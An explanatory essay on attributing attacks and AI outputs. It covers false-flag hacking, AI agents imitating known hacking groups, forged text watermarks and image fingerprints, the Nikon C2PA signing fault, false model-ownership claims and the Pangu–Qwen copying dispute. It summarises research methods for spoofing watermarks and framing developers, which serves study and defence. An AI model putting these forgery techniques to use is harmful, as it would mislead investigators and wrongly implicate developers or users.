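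Framing Iran was therefore probably a by-product, though perhaps a welcome one. NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* states that the attacks would have looked Iranian to the victims, but British officials told reporters they knew of no public incident wrongly blamed on Iran. Symantec published the opposite mistake in June 2019, when it described Neuron as Turla's own program four months before the two agencies judged it very likely Iranian. Anyone who relied on that description could have blamed Russia for an Iranian break-in.

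This method requires the skill to break into another state's spying operation. It defeats the kind of test that exposed Olympic Destroyer's forged header, because the tools and servers are genuine. The two agencies exposed Turla because it mixed the Iranian tools and servers with its own, and because they could compare many victims and see who was connecting to the Iranian programs.

### What language models change

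Language models have already made one old giveaway much less useful. A current chatbot could have answered Motherboard's reporter in fluent Romanian.

There is less evidence that AI agents can imitate a known hacking group's behaviour. In experiments by Balassone and colleagues on a poorly defended company network, the agents imitated Cozy Bear, a Russian group, most closely and Lazarus least closely. On a second network, divided into separate zones, they made little progress and showed only 4–8% of the relevant techniques in the groups' profiles. In all 20 experiments, the agents began by scanning the network and guessing passwords. None wrote its own malware, encrypted its communications or removed its traces, as several of the real groups do.

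The paper describes the imitations both as good enough to pass for the real groups and as "too generic". These judgments rest on different measures. Most of what the agents did on the company network fitted the assigned profile, but across all the experiments they displayed at most about a third of the techniques in it. An analyst comparing an agent's techniques with those of Lazarus would often have found them typical of the group, but would also have noticed that many others were missing. Because groups share many techniques, a fairer test would check whether an agent posing as Lazarus fits Lazarus better than it fits the other four groups.

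Balassone and colleagues predict that false flags will become "trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model. Their experiments didn't test whether analysts would blame the wrong group, and nearly all of them used one attacking model and one set of supporting software. A preliminary repeat with different software gave similar results for two of the five groups.

Imitating a programmer's style will probably become easier too. Quiring and colleagues had to build their code changes by hand for C++, whereas a language model can rewrite a program on request in many programming languages. The team's 2019 success rates don't measure how often such rewrites would fool an investigator.

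### The false flags that nobody notices

Investigators discovered every deception described here, which makes these cases a poor guide to how common false flags are. As The Cipher Brief points out, a successful false flag doesn't look like one, and the blame falls on whoever was framed. If investigators had exposed 20 false flags, the true total could be 25 or 200, depending on whether they caught four in five or one in ten.

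The known cases probably also make mimics look more careless than they are, because investigators are more likely to catch those who leave Arabic, Hindi and English clues in the same family of malware than those who consistently imitate one country.

Some supposed false flags may not be false flags. In 2015 a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army hacked the Saudi foreign ministry. Many researchers thought it was an Iranian front, but Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade suspected Fancy Bear, partly because the hackers used an email service and a block of internet addresses that Fancy Bear favoured. They admitted they had no solid proof. Other groups could use the same services, and the hackers might even have been Yemenis.

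A better estimate would start with attacks whose culprits became known through a confession, a defector's testimony or other evidence independent of the technical clues. Researchers could then check how often planted evidence had led investigators to blame somebody else. The sample would be small, though, and would leave out culprits who never confessed and whom nobody informed on.

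## Forging the marks that tie text and images to an AI model

Hackers mostly forge clues that attackers normally leave by accident, such as language settings and coding habits. An AI developer can also mark its model's output on purpose, so that people can later tell where a text or an image came from. The more people trust such a mark, the more useful a forged one is to anyone who wants the developer blamed for something its model didn't produce.

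### How a text watermark works

A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The best-known kind of text watermark changes these scores. At each step, a secret key and the preceding token determine a "green" list, often half of the vocabulary, and the model raises the score of every token on it. The list keeps changing and looks random to anyone without the key.

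*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a boost that makes a green word about 20 times as likely as a "red" one if the two were equally likely before. The boost has little effect where only one word fits, so marked text still contains red words.

A detector with the key works out the green list for each position and counts the green words. If g of the T words in a text are green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the score is

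z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Here γT is the average number of green words expected in ordinary text, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that average. Suppose T is 200, γ is 0.5 and g is 130. Ordinary text would contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, so z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Only about one in 70,000 ordinary texts of this length would contain 130 or more green words by chance. An and colleagues' detector labels a text as watermarked only when z reaches 4. Longer texts give clearer results. If 65% of the words are green, z is 2.1 for 50 words and 8.5 for 800.

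A score of 4.2 is strong evidence that something favoured the green words, but much weaker evidence that the developer's model wrote the text. The one in 70,000 is only the probability that a score that high would occur by chance. Someone may have edited the model's text, or trained another model to favour the same words. Planted code weakened the clue against A in the same way in the two-suspect example.

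### Editing genuine text

The simplest way to forge a watermarked text is to take one that really came from the model and change its meaning. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a watermarked tribute to an award winner called K.G. The forger turns the tribute into an attack by changing "problem-solver" to "troublemaker" and making similar swaps throughout. The share of green words falls only from 95% to 85%. In a 200-word text with a γ of 0.5, that would still give a z of 9.9. The forger doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

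If 95% of a 200-word text is green, such a forger could replace about two words in five without regard to colour before z fell to 4, even though each replacement also changes the green list for the next word. Reversing the meaning of a text usually takes far fewer changes.

The weakness exists because developers design watermarks to survive editing. Otherwise, a student could disguise a machine-written essay by swapping in a few synonyms. But a detector that only counts green words can't detect whether an edit changed "good" to "excellent" or to "bad". A watermark that disappeared after any edit would stop this kind of forgery, but anyone could remove it by changing a word.

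Liu and colleagues tried to solve this with a watermark that survives changes of wording but not changes of meaning. Their green list depends on the meaning of the entire text instead of on the preceding word. They trained a small model to produce similar lists for an original text and its paraphrase, and a different list for a version with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. The detector works out the list from the text it is checking, so a forger who reverses the meaning also changes which words count as green.

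They tested the watermark on 200 news-style texts, with these results for one of the two models they used:

| Text checked | Ordinary green-list watermark | Meaning-based watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Paraphrased | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| Sentiment reversed | 98.9 | 34.7 |
| Hate speech inserted | 100.0 | 34.4 |

Each number is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing would give 50. The defence worked against both kinds of tampering and reduced ordinary detection only slightly. Tampered texts tended to score even lower than unmarked ones.

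It doesn't resolve the whole conflict, since paraphrasing still hides both watermarks much of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested the same kinds of tampering they had used in training. They didn't test changes that leave the tone alone, such as a forger changing the dose in medical advice. The method also needs a finished text, so a chatbot would have to write each answer and then rewrite it with the watermark.

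### Working out the secret pattern

A forger who wants to write something new has to know, at least roughly, which words are green. One way to find out is to compare a lot of marked text with ordinary text. Words that follow "the" more often in the marked text are probably on the green list for "the". De-Mark infers the lists from repeated outputs. When An and colleagues tested this earlier method, 73% of its forged book reports passed as marked with a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 unmarked texts.

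If a developer lets the public use its detector, a forger can also submit drafts and keep the ones in which it finds the mark. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes many queries. The developer could limit queries or keep the detector private, but with a private detector, outsiders would have to take the developer's word for the results.

Counting words works badly against "distortion-free" watermarks, which don't make any word more common on average. The model keeps its usual probabilities but picks each word using a secret sequence of random numbers instead of fresh ones. *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a forger may still be able to recover these numbers from samples of watermarked text.

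They simplified the vocabulary to two symbols, 0 and 1. At each position, the model produces a 1 if the secret number is greater than a probability q, which depends on the text so far, and a 0 otherwise. Each sample narrows the range in which the secret number can lie. If the model produced a 1 when q was 0.45 and a 0 when q was 0.60, the number lies between those values, and the method estimates it as the midpoint, 0.525. Reynolds and colleagues extended the calculation to cases where the sequence starts at an unknown point or some of the samples are corrupted.

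Text forged with the estimated numbers needed about 20 symbols to pass as watermarked, the same as text made with the real ones. When 5% of the samples were corrupted, forged text needed more than 45. But the test was easy. The model, OPT-125M, is tiny by current standards, and the detector's threshold would flag one in 20 unmarked texts. The method also uses the exact value of q, which a chatbot's users normally can't see. The experiment shows that avoiding distortion doesn't by itself keep the key secret, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover a commercial chatbot's key this way.

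### Training another model to reproduce the mark

A forger may not need to understand the watermark. A model trained on another model's watermarked output tends to pick up some of the watermark, an effect researchers call radioactivity. Developers can use this effect to find out who has copied their models, but An and colleagues used it to forge watermarks.

They collected about 10,000 marked texts from a target model, trained a smaller model on them, and compared the smaller model's word preferences before and after training. Averaging over many texts largely cancelled out changes related to subject matter and left the preference for green words. They then added an amplified version of that preference to an unmarked model as it wrote. The detector flagged 19% of book reports as marked with training alone, and 51% with the amplified preference.

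The table shows how often genuine and forged texts passed, again with a detector that flags one in 1,000 unmarked texts. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, changes how a model picks among likely words and has no green list.

| Target model and watermark | Kind of text | Genuine texts that passed | Forged texts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, green list | Book reports | 65% | 51% |
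| Llama 3.2 3B, green list | Book reports | 74% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynthID | Creative writing | 96% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynthID | Book reports | Not given | 8% |

An and colleagues conclude that their method has a "universal ability" to imitate such patterns, but the 8% contradicts this. When they forged SynthID book reports against the smaller Llama model, only 1% passed. The paper also gives two different rates, 85% and 64%, for green-list creative writing in what seems to be the same test. The attack worked across model families, though less well. When small Llama models imitated watermarked models from OpenAI and Microsoft, 35–42% of their texts passed the detector.

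These rates show how much forgery weakens the evidence. Suppose investigators start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a harmful book report came from the larger Llama model, and a 50% chance that it came from an innocent writer who has never heard of the watermark. If the detector finds the watermark, the probability that the model wrote it rises to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.001), or more than 99%. If the alternative is a forger using DITTO, it rises only to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.51), or 56%. For the smaller Llama model, it falls to 43%, because forgeries pass the detector more often than the model's own text does. The forged marks on that model's book reports were typically much stronger than genuine ones. A developer could treat an unusually strong mark as a warning sign, but forgers can make their marks weaker.

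Collecting 10,000 samples takes effort, and a developer might notice. Huang and colleagues needed only 100 pairs of texts, each with an unmarked text and a watermarked model's paraphrase of it. They trained small models by trial and error to rewrite text. The training rewarded words that were more likely given the watermarked paraphrase than given the original, especially where several words would fit. It also rewarded keeping the meaning and kept the models close to the example paraphrases.

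They tested five attacking models against six watermarks and counted a forgery as successful only if the text passed the detector and kept its meaning. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded 52–62% of the time against five of the watermarks and 36% against the sixth. Its best result, 62.0%, was against a distortion-free watermark called PF. A model trained by plain imitation on 10,000 pairs succeeded only 6.0% of the time against the same watermark.

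Plain imitation did about as well as the new method against some of the green-list watermarks, and occasionally better, so the method's main advance is that it needs much less data. The result for PF was also unstable, as other attacking models succeeded 29–50% of the time, and giving the best one 200 pairs instead of 100 cut its success rate to 25%. Still, if 100 samples can be enough, developers can't rely on limiting how much each user collects.

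A forger who wants a company blamed for a particular false statement has a harder task than one who will accept any text that passes the detector. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, 94% of DITTO's texts passed, but only 56% both passed and kept their intended meaning.

### Fingerprints in images

Image generators leave faint patterns in their pictures even without an added watermark. Researchers have used these patterns, called model fingerprints, to identify which generator made an image. They often reported more than 90% accuracy but seldom tested what happens when someone tampers with the image.

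In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 fingerprinting methods against five kinds of attack, using images from 12 generators. In three, the attacker has the detector; these differ in how directly the attacker can calculate which changes will mislead it. In the fourth, the attacker knows only which generators the detector distinguishes, and trains a stand-in detector on their images. The fifth uses ordinary changes such as compression, blurring and resizing, which can remove a fingerprint but can't forge a chosen one. The calculated attacks changed each colour value by at most 2.5% of its range, too little for people to notice.

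The table shows five of the methods. "With detector" gives the best result among the three attacks that use the real one.

| Method, and what it examines | Accuracy without attack | Removal, with detector | Removal, with stand-in | Forgery, with detector | Forgery, with stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang20: features a neural network has learned | 98.5% | 100% | 78.2% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Giudice21: frequency statistics | 94.9% | 100% | 92.7% | 98.9% | 14.0% |
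| Song24-Freq: differences from real photos in frequency | 84.2% | 31.1% | 70.6% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Dzanic20: the strength of fine detail | 79.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Marra19a: noise left after smoothing | 66.7% | 100% | 9.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% |

Forgery was harder than removal because a forger has to make the detector identify a particular wrong generator as the source, while removal succeeds with any of the 11 wrong ones. With only two generators, the two tasks would be the same.

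Attackers who had the detector succeeded in more than 97% of forgeries against four of the 14 methods. With only a stand-in, they never succeeded more than 25.5% of the time, and against half of the methods their success rate stayed below 7%. Some of the stand-in successes may be luck. If the stand-in attack's successful removals against Wang20 were spread evenly over the 11 other generators, they would hit any given one about 7% of the time, slightly more often than the deliberate forgeries did.

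The rates for stand-in attacks may also be too high. Yao and Juarez made six versions of each altered image and counted a success if any of them fooled the detector, but an attacker without access to the detector wouldn't know which version to publish. On the other hand, they chose the generator to be framed at random, and a real forger could choose an easy one. Generators whose fingerprints were hard to remove tended to be easier to frame. These were mostly diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, and variational autoencoders, which build one from a compressed description.

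All 12 generators were research models trained on the same collection of face photographs, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial image services. Those services could be harder to tell apart in the first place, because there are many more of them and some share training data and methods.

Removing a mark can also get an innocent developer blamed, because these detectors always pick somebody from a list, as does the software that identifies programmers by their coding style.

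### Keeping part of the test secret

The attacks work best when attackers can study the detector. A follow-up paper, *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), proposes a test that depends on a secret key. For each generator, the key selects 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256-by-256-pixel image, and the investigator trains a model on that generator's images alone to predict those values. The model learns the generator's patterns, so it predicts more accurately on that generator's images than on others. The investigator runs every generator's model on a disputed image and attributes the image to the generator whose model has the smallest error.

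An attacker who knows exactly how SPRINT works but lacks the key still doesn't know which values matter. A stand-in built with a guessed key learns to predict the wrong values, so changes that fool it rarely fool the real test. SPRINT identified the correct generator from the same set of 12 in 99.2% of cases. Attackers who knew the method but not the key removed the fingerprint in 0.5% of cases and forged a chosen one in 0.1%. Results were similar for six closely related versions of a single generator.

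Hiding part of an existing test doesn't work as well. When Yao and Juarez kept about half of the 63 measurements in Giudice21 secret, forgery by attackers who could see the rest fell from 99.8% to 14.9%. But accuracy also fell, from 93.6% to 77.1%, and stand-in attacks still removed the fingerprint more than 90% of the time.

SPRINT's protection lasts only as long as most of the secret does:

| Secret values the attacker knows | Removal | Forgery |
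|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| All 32 | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Yao and Juarez assumed that attackers couldn't submit images to the real detector and learn from its answers, so a public checking service would need separate testing. Outsiders also can't repeat a detection test without the secret key, so they have to trust whoever holds it, which is a problem if that person is also the accuser.

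SPRINT can also check a single claimed source instead of choosing from a list, which would reduce the risk of blaming the wrong generator when the real one isn't on the list. With the six related versions, it accepted 95% of genuine images and wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from the other versions. Yao and Juarez didn't test whether a forger could fool it in this mode.

### Signed records

A provenance record relies on a digital signature instead of faint patterns. The camera or program that makes a file signs its record. Camera makers and others have agreed on a common format through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. An issuer provides a certificate confirming that the signing key belongs to a particular device or company. heise online's *Photo news* compares this to the certificate behind the lock symbol in a web browser, which the issuer can also revoke.

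Forging a valid signature by studying signed files, as forgers do with watermarks, isn't feasible. A valid signature proves that the data hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signer had the key. It doesn't prove that what was signed was true. Also, a camera's record that it took a picture can be accurate even if it only photographed a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* therefore includes a separate check that the subject was three-dimensional.

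Anyone who steals a key can sign any file in the owner's name, and the signatures will be as valid as the owner's. The issuer can revoke the certificate, but that also casts doubt on everything the owner signed honestly, unless there is independent proof of when each signature was made. The system for news organisations that Canon (2026) announced in May includes trusted timestamps, which can provide that proof.

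A faulty device can certify a false origin without any theft. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera, with a signing service that it said "increases the credibility of images". Within about a week, photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. The fault was in a mode that combines two exposures into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the camera accepted a file from a different camera as one of the exposures. Horshack took the other with the lens cap on, so the signed result showed only the borrowed picture. The result passed a check with an online tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes these records.

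Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He did this without stealing a key or breaking any encryption, and the picture ended up with a genuine signature attached to a false record.

Nikon suspended the service and then emailed users to say it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email. Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the proof their certificates provided. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign images until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service.

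Revocation didn't stop the false pictures from passing, because the available checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed, and he asked the developers of one tool to turn it on by default. Nikon couldn't fix this because it doesn't control the tools. Nikon's service was still disabled almost a year later, in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

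The fault made an AI-generated picture look like a photograph, so it implicated no AI company. But an attacker could similarly frame a company that signs its model's images, by stealing the company's key or getting its system to sign a picture the model hadn't made.

### From the laboratory to a real accusation

None of these studies of watermarks and fingerprints describes a real case of someone using a forged mark to frame an AI company. The forgeries in them are experiments, and Horshack publicised the Nikon fault himself. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful forgery would look as if the model really had produced something harmful.

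A forger also has simpler options. Someone who wants a harmful text with a company's watermark can try to get the company's model to write it, in which case the watermark is genuine. Someone who only wants the public to blame the company can post a faked screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which takes no technical skill. Forging a watermark makes more sense when the people assigning blame will run the detector and trust the result, so forgers will have more reason to do it if courts and regulators start relying on detectors.

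## False claims about who built or copied a model

A forged watermark gets a company blamed for a text or picture it didn't make. A rival can also falsely accuse the company of copying the rival's model. The rival prepares the false evidence itself, and can do so before the company has trained its own model.

### How an owner tries to prove copying

Someone can copy a model by taking its weights or by distillation. The owner usually can't inspect the suspect model's weights, so it compares the two models' answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 methods for doing this and found that the methods follow much the same procedure. Those the researchers tested apply to image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories.

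The owner starts with a set of test pictures and answers that its own model gives but an independent model shouldn't. It mostly picks wrong answers, because good models tend to agree when they are right. With a watermark, the owner trains its model to make the chosen mistakes. With a fingerprint, it leaves the model unchanged and looks for existing mistakes that copies are likely to inherit.

The owner then registers the model and the test, and receives a timestamp. If the owner later accuses someone, a judge checks that the test matches the registration and that the suspect didn't register first. The judge also runs the test on both models. If both give enough of the registered answers, the owner wins.

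A model is judged to be a copy if its share of the registered answers reaches a threshold. In one experiment with the Adi method, independent models gave up to 10% of those answers and known copies gave at least 48%. A threshold of 10% would catch copies easily but might also falsely implicate an innocent developer. If the threshold were 48%, a thief could avoid detection by altering the copy slightly. Liu and colleagues consider a value in between, here 29%, the most sensible in practice.

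### Registering a test that innocent models will also pass

The timestamp prevents an accuser from studying a rival's model and then designing a test to match it. But an accuser doesn't need to see the rival's model if it can predict how that model will behave. The false claim attack works as follows:

1. The accuser trains its own model and a few others for the same task, using data similar to what competitors are likely to use.
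2. It makes small changes to some pictures until all of its models misclassify them. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and those that fool several models often fool models the attacker has never seen.
3. It registers its model, the altered pictures and the wrong answers.
4. A competitor later trains a model independently and makes many of the same mistakes.
5. The accuser asks the judge to run the test. The competitor's model passes it, and the accuser has the earlier timestamp.

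An honest owner who uses fingerprints and a dishonest accuser both look for mistakes that copies share, but only the honest owner discards those that independent models also make.

Liu and colleagues tried this against six methods, with 100 pictures in each test. The table shows five of the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The accuser and the innocent developer used different model designs and trained on different pictures, which made the attack harder.

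| Method | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (watermark) | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| EWE (watermark) | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Li (watermark) | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| DAWN (watermark) | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Lukas (fingerprint) | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

The innocent model scored above the middle threshold every time. The attack also beat the sixth method, which checks for signs that the suspect model learned from the owner's training data. Liu and colleagues' figures show that both Li and DAWN withstood the attack at the strict threshold in this setting, although they write that only Li did. Li's strict threshold gives little practical protection, since a real thief could escape by changing a single answer.

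The attack also worked against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces, although the researchers knew nothing about its design or training data. Rekognition gave about 68% of the registered answers. That was enough to fail all five of these tests even at the strict thresholds, which were lower in this experiment, at no more than 59%.

A false claim also requires few resources. Creating the altered pictures took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, plus the time to train up to ten extra models. On CIFAR-10, the accuser could beat the middle thresholds with a model that was right only 75% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the model the accuser claimed to own.

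The judge can defend against the attack by training independent models and running the accuser's test on them. If these models also look stolen, the test is worthless. An accuser who files many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and design a test that doesn't flag them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting claims or making them expensive. The judge could also create the test pictures. For fingerprints, the judge need only do this when a dispute arises, but for watermarks, the owner would have to involve the judge before releasing each model.

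A developer can protect itself by training its model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the innocent model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but also reduced its ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The lower score would still exceed Adi's middle threshold of 29%.

### Asking for a chosen pattern

Some newer methods compare how similarly two models respond to a set of pictures, whether or not the responses are right. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *FIT-Print* that an accuser can cheat by making the pictures unusually easy. All competent models then give the right answer with high confidence, which makes them look related.

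They tested this on three methods, using models that recognise dog breeds or flowers. With ModelDiff, the average distance between the accuser's dog model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models now looked more like copies than the real ones did. The evidence against the other two methods is weaker. With Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the copies' 0.095. SAC hardly distinguished copies from independent models even before the attack.

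These methods can also lead to false accusations against developers when nobody cheats. In 144 comparisons between unrelated models, SAC reported copying 39.6% of the time, IPGuard (an older method) 30.6%, Zest 7.6% and ModelDiff 4.0%.

Shao and colleagues' solution is to make the test produce a pattern that the owner chose in advance. In their main experiments, the pattern was a logo of 256 black or white squares, each represented by one bit. In one version, the owner makes an altered copy of a picture for each bit and measures how similarly the owner's model responds to the original and the copy. High similarity counts as one colour and low similarity as the other. The owner adjusts the alterations until the results reproduce the logo, then registers the model, the pictures and the logo.

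A suspect model counts as a copy if it gets at most 80 of the 256 bits wrong. A model with random bits would get about 128 wrong and would have about a one in a billion chance of getting 80 or fewer wrong. An accuser can easily find pictures on which independent models agree, but getting all those models to reproduce a particular logo is much harder.

The method recognised all 48 copies and raised no false alarm in the 144 comparisons. Shao and colleagues also let a dishonest accuser use independent models while adjusting the pictures, and the innocent models still had too many errors to count as copies. However, the one-in-a-billion figure applies only to random bits, so it doesn't limit what an accuser could achieve with carefully chosen pictures. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of security.

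Their main experiments used small image classifiers. They also got the method to produce the chosen pattern with two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, but didn't report testing false claims on those models. The method depends on a trustworthy organisation to register models, and no such organisation exists yet.

### A signature in a language model's probabilities

For large language models, there is another kind of evidence, which doesn't require a special test. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) showed in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* how to recognise a model from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens.

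Just before calculating these probabilities, nearly all current language models rescale an internal vector of d numbers to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The model's final layer then stretches, rotates and shifts this sphere into an ellipse with d dimensions. The stretching and rotation depend on the weights, so each model has its own ellipse.

In two dimensions, suppose that the sphere is a circle of radius 1 and that the final layer doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Every output (a, b) then satisfies

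(a / 2)² + b² = 1.

The output (1.2, 0.8) passes, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The output (1.2, 0.5) gives 0.61, so another model must have produced it. The real check converts the probabilities back into the scores they came from, then applies the same test in thousands of dimensions. It needs only the probabilities for a single token.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse check on four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. The right model's ellipse was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check could also distinguish the finished Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before the end of training.

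A forger without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. This takes five points in two dimensions and about d(d + 3)/2 points in d dimensions, or about 33.6 million for a 70-billion-parameter model with a d of 8,192. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, a small old model, and more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Collecting it for the 70-billion-parameter model would have cost more than $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's price.

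A government could afford that, so the calculation that follows is the bigger obstacle. With the best known methods, the time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that fitting the ellipse for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. The estimate is rough because they timed the calculation only up to a d of 256. The larger model's d of 8,192 is 32 times that, which multiplies the time by about a billion. They also can't rule out a faster method, and they describe the protection as far weaker than that of cryptography.

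The person checking an output needs the ellipse, but not the rest of the weights or the user's prompt. They also need the model's probabilities, so they can't check a screenshot or a copied answer this way. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave users access to these probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that makes AI companies give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied producing it, the third party could check who was right. This would protect the company from invented answers, but it has several gaps:

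- Anyone who has the ellipse can forge outputs with it, including the third party. The signature therefore offers no protection against forgery for open-weight models, because anyone can read the ellipse from their published weights.
- A forger could collect genuine outputs from different conversations and join them to make a sentence the model never wrote. A record of everything the model had produced would expose this, but might be very expensive to keep.
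- Changing the final layer changes the ellipse. A thief can therefore easily remove the signature, and a missing signature doesn't show that a model is original.

The signature can therefore help show which model produced an output, but it is little help in deciding whether one model was copied from another.

### When a model gives the wrong name

People who suspect copying often start by asking the model who made it. The answer is poor evidence, even when one company's chatbot identifies itself as another's. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name, and a model trained on them may repeat the most common name. Distillation can have the same effect if the training examples include the other model giving its name. The model does not contain the other company's weights in either case.

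Suppose that 30% of models distilled from a rival name that rival as their maker, and so do 10% of models that learned only from the web. An investigator who thought there was a 10% chance of distillation should raise that estimate to only 25% after a model names the rival. This evidence is also easy to fake, because a user can tell a chatbot to claim another maker and then publish only its answer. Someone who did copy a model can remove the evidence by training the copy to give their own name instead.

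Similar answers are also weak evidence of copying. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, note that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. Shared knowledge of something obscure is stronger evidence. In 2024, investigators tested the model Llama3-V on rare inscriptions from ancient Chinese oracle bones that a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, could read. The results helped show that Llama3-V was largely a copy of the Chinese model.

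### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

When both models are open-weight, an accuser can compare the weights directly. On 30 June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, made by its Chinese competitor Alibaba. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the allegation was mainly that Huawei had misrepresented where its model came from.

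Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. HonestAGI believed that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had turned the ordinary model into a mixture of experts and trained it further. The paper lists six authors, but zhangxinyue (2025) described its author in TMTPost as an unnamed person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

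Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked at how the spread of a model's weights changes from layer to layer. Each layer of a language model has four sets of "attention" weights, which help it relate the words in a text to one another. For each set, the researchers calculated the standard deviation in every layer and plotted the results as a curve. They then measured the correlation between two models' curves, which is 1 if the curves have exactly the same shape and about 0 if they are unrelated.

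The correlations between Pangu and Qwen for the four sets were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so independent models generally scored lower. But pairs of Qwen models scored from 0.4 to 0.9. Similar designs and training methods can therefore bring the correlation close to the Pangu figure, though Huawei and Alibaba had supposedly worked independently.

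Yoon and colleagues also looked at models whose origins were public. A model that Nvidia had built from Llama 3.1 had curves almost identical to the original's. An upcycled Qwen model, the closest parallel to the Pangu allegation, also strongly resembled its parent. But the researchers didn't give correlations for these cases, so it is hard to say whether 0.927 is typical of an upcycled model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also pointed to innovations in the model's design and said the model was the first large one built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. These statements don't explain the correlation, since a company can also train an upcycled model on its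 own chips.

The accusers had also found notices in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei said it had used other developers' open-source code and followed the licences. The notices fit that explanation and the accusation equally well, because a developer can reuse code without reusing weights.

HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder reported that an archived copy was still available. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) write in *modelDNA* that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute.

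Researchers have since tested the accusers' method on other models. This matters because the accusers chose both the method and the comparison models, and someone who tries enough measurements will eventually find one that makes two models look alike. On a benchmark used by Zhang and Goldstein, the method scored related pairs of models higher than unrelated pairs 99.5% of the time. It identified 99.2% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones.

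If those rates applied to Pangu, a match would raise an initial suspicion from 10% to 92%, or from 1% to 50%. The rates may not apply, because Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, far more than most developers use to adapt an existing model.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the method and several others on more than 110 pairs of models. The method gave high scores to models built from the same base, as the accusers said it would. But it often failed to distinguish independent models from models of different sizes in the same series, so independent models don't always score as low as the range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests.

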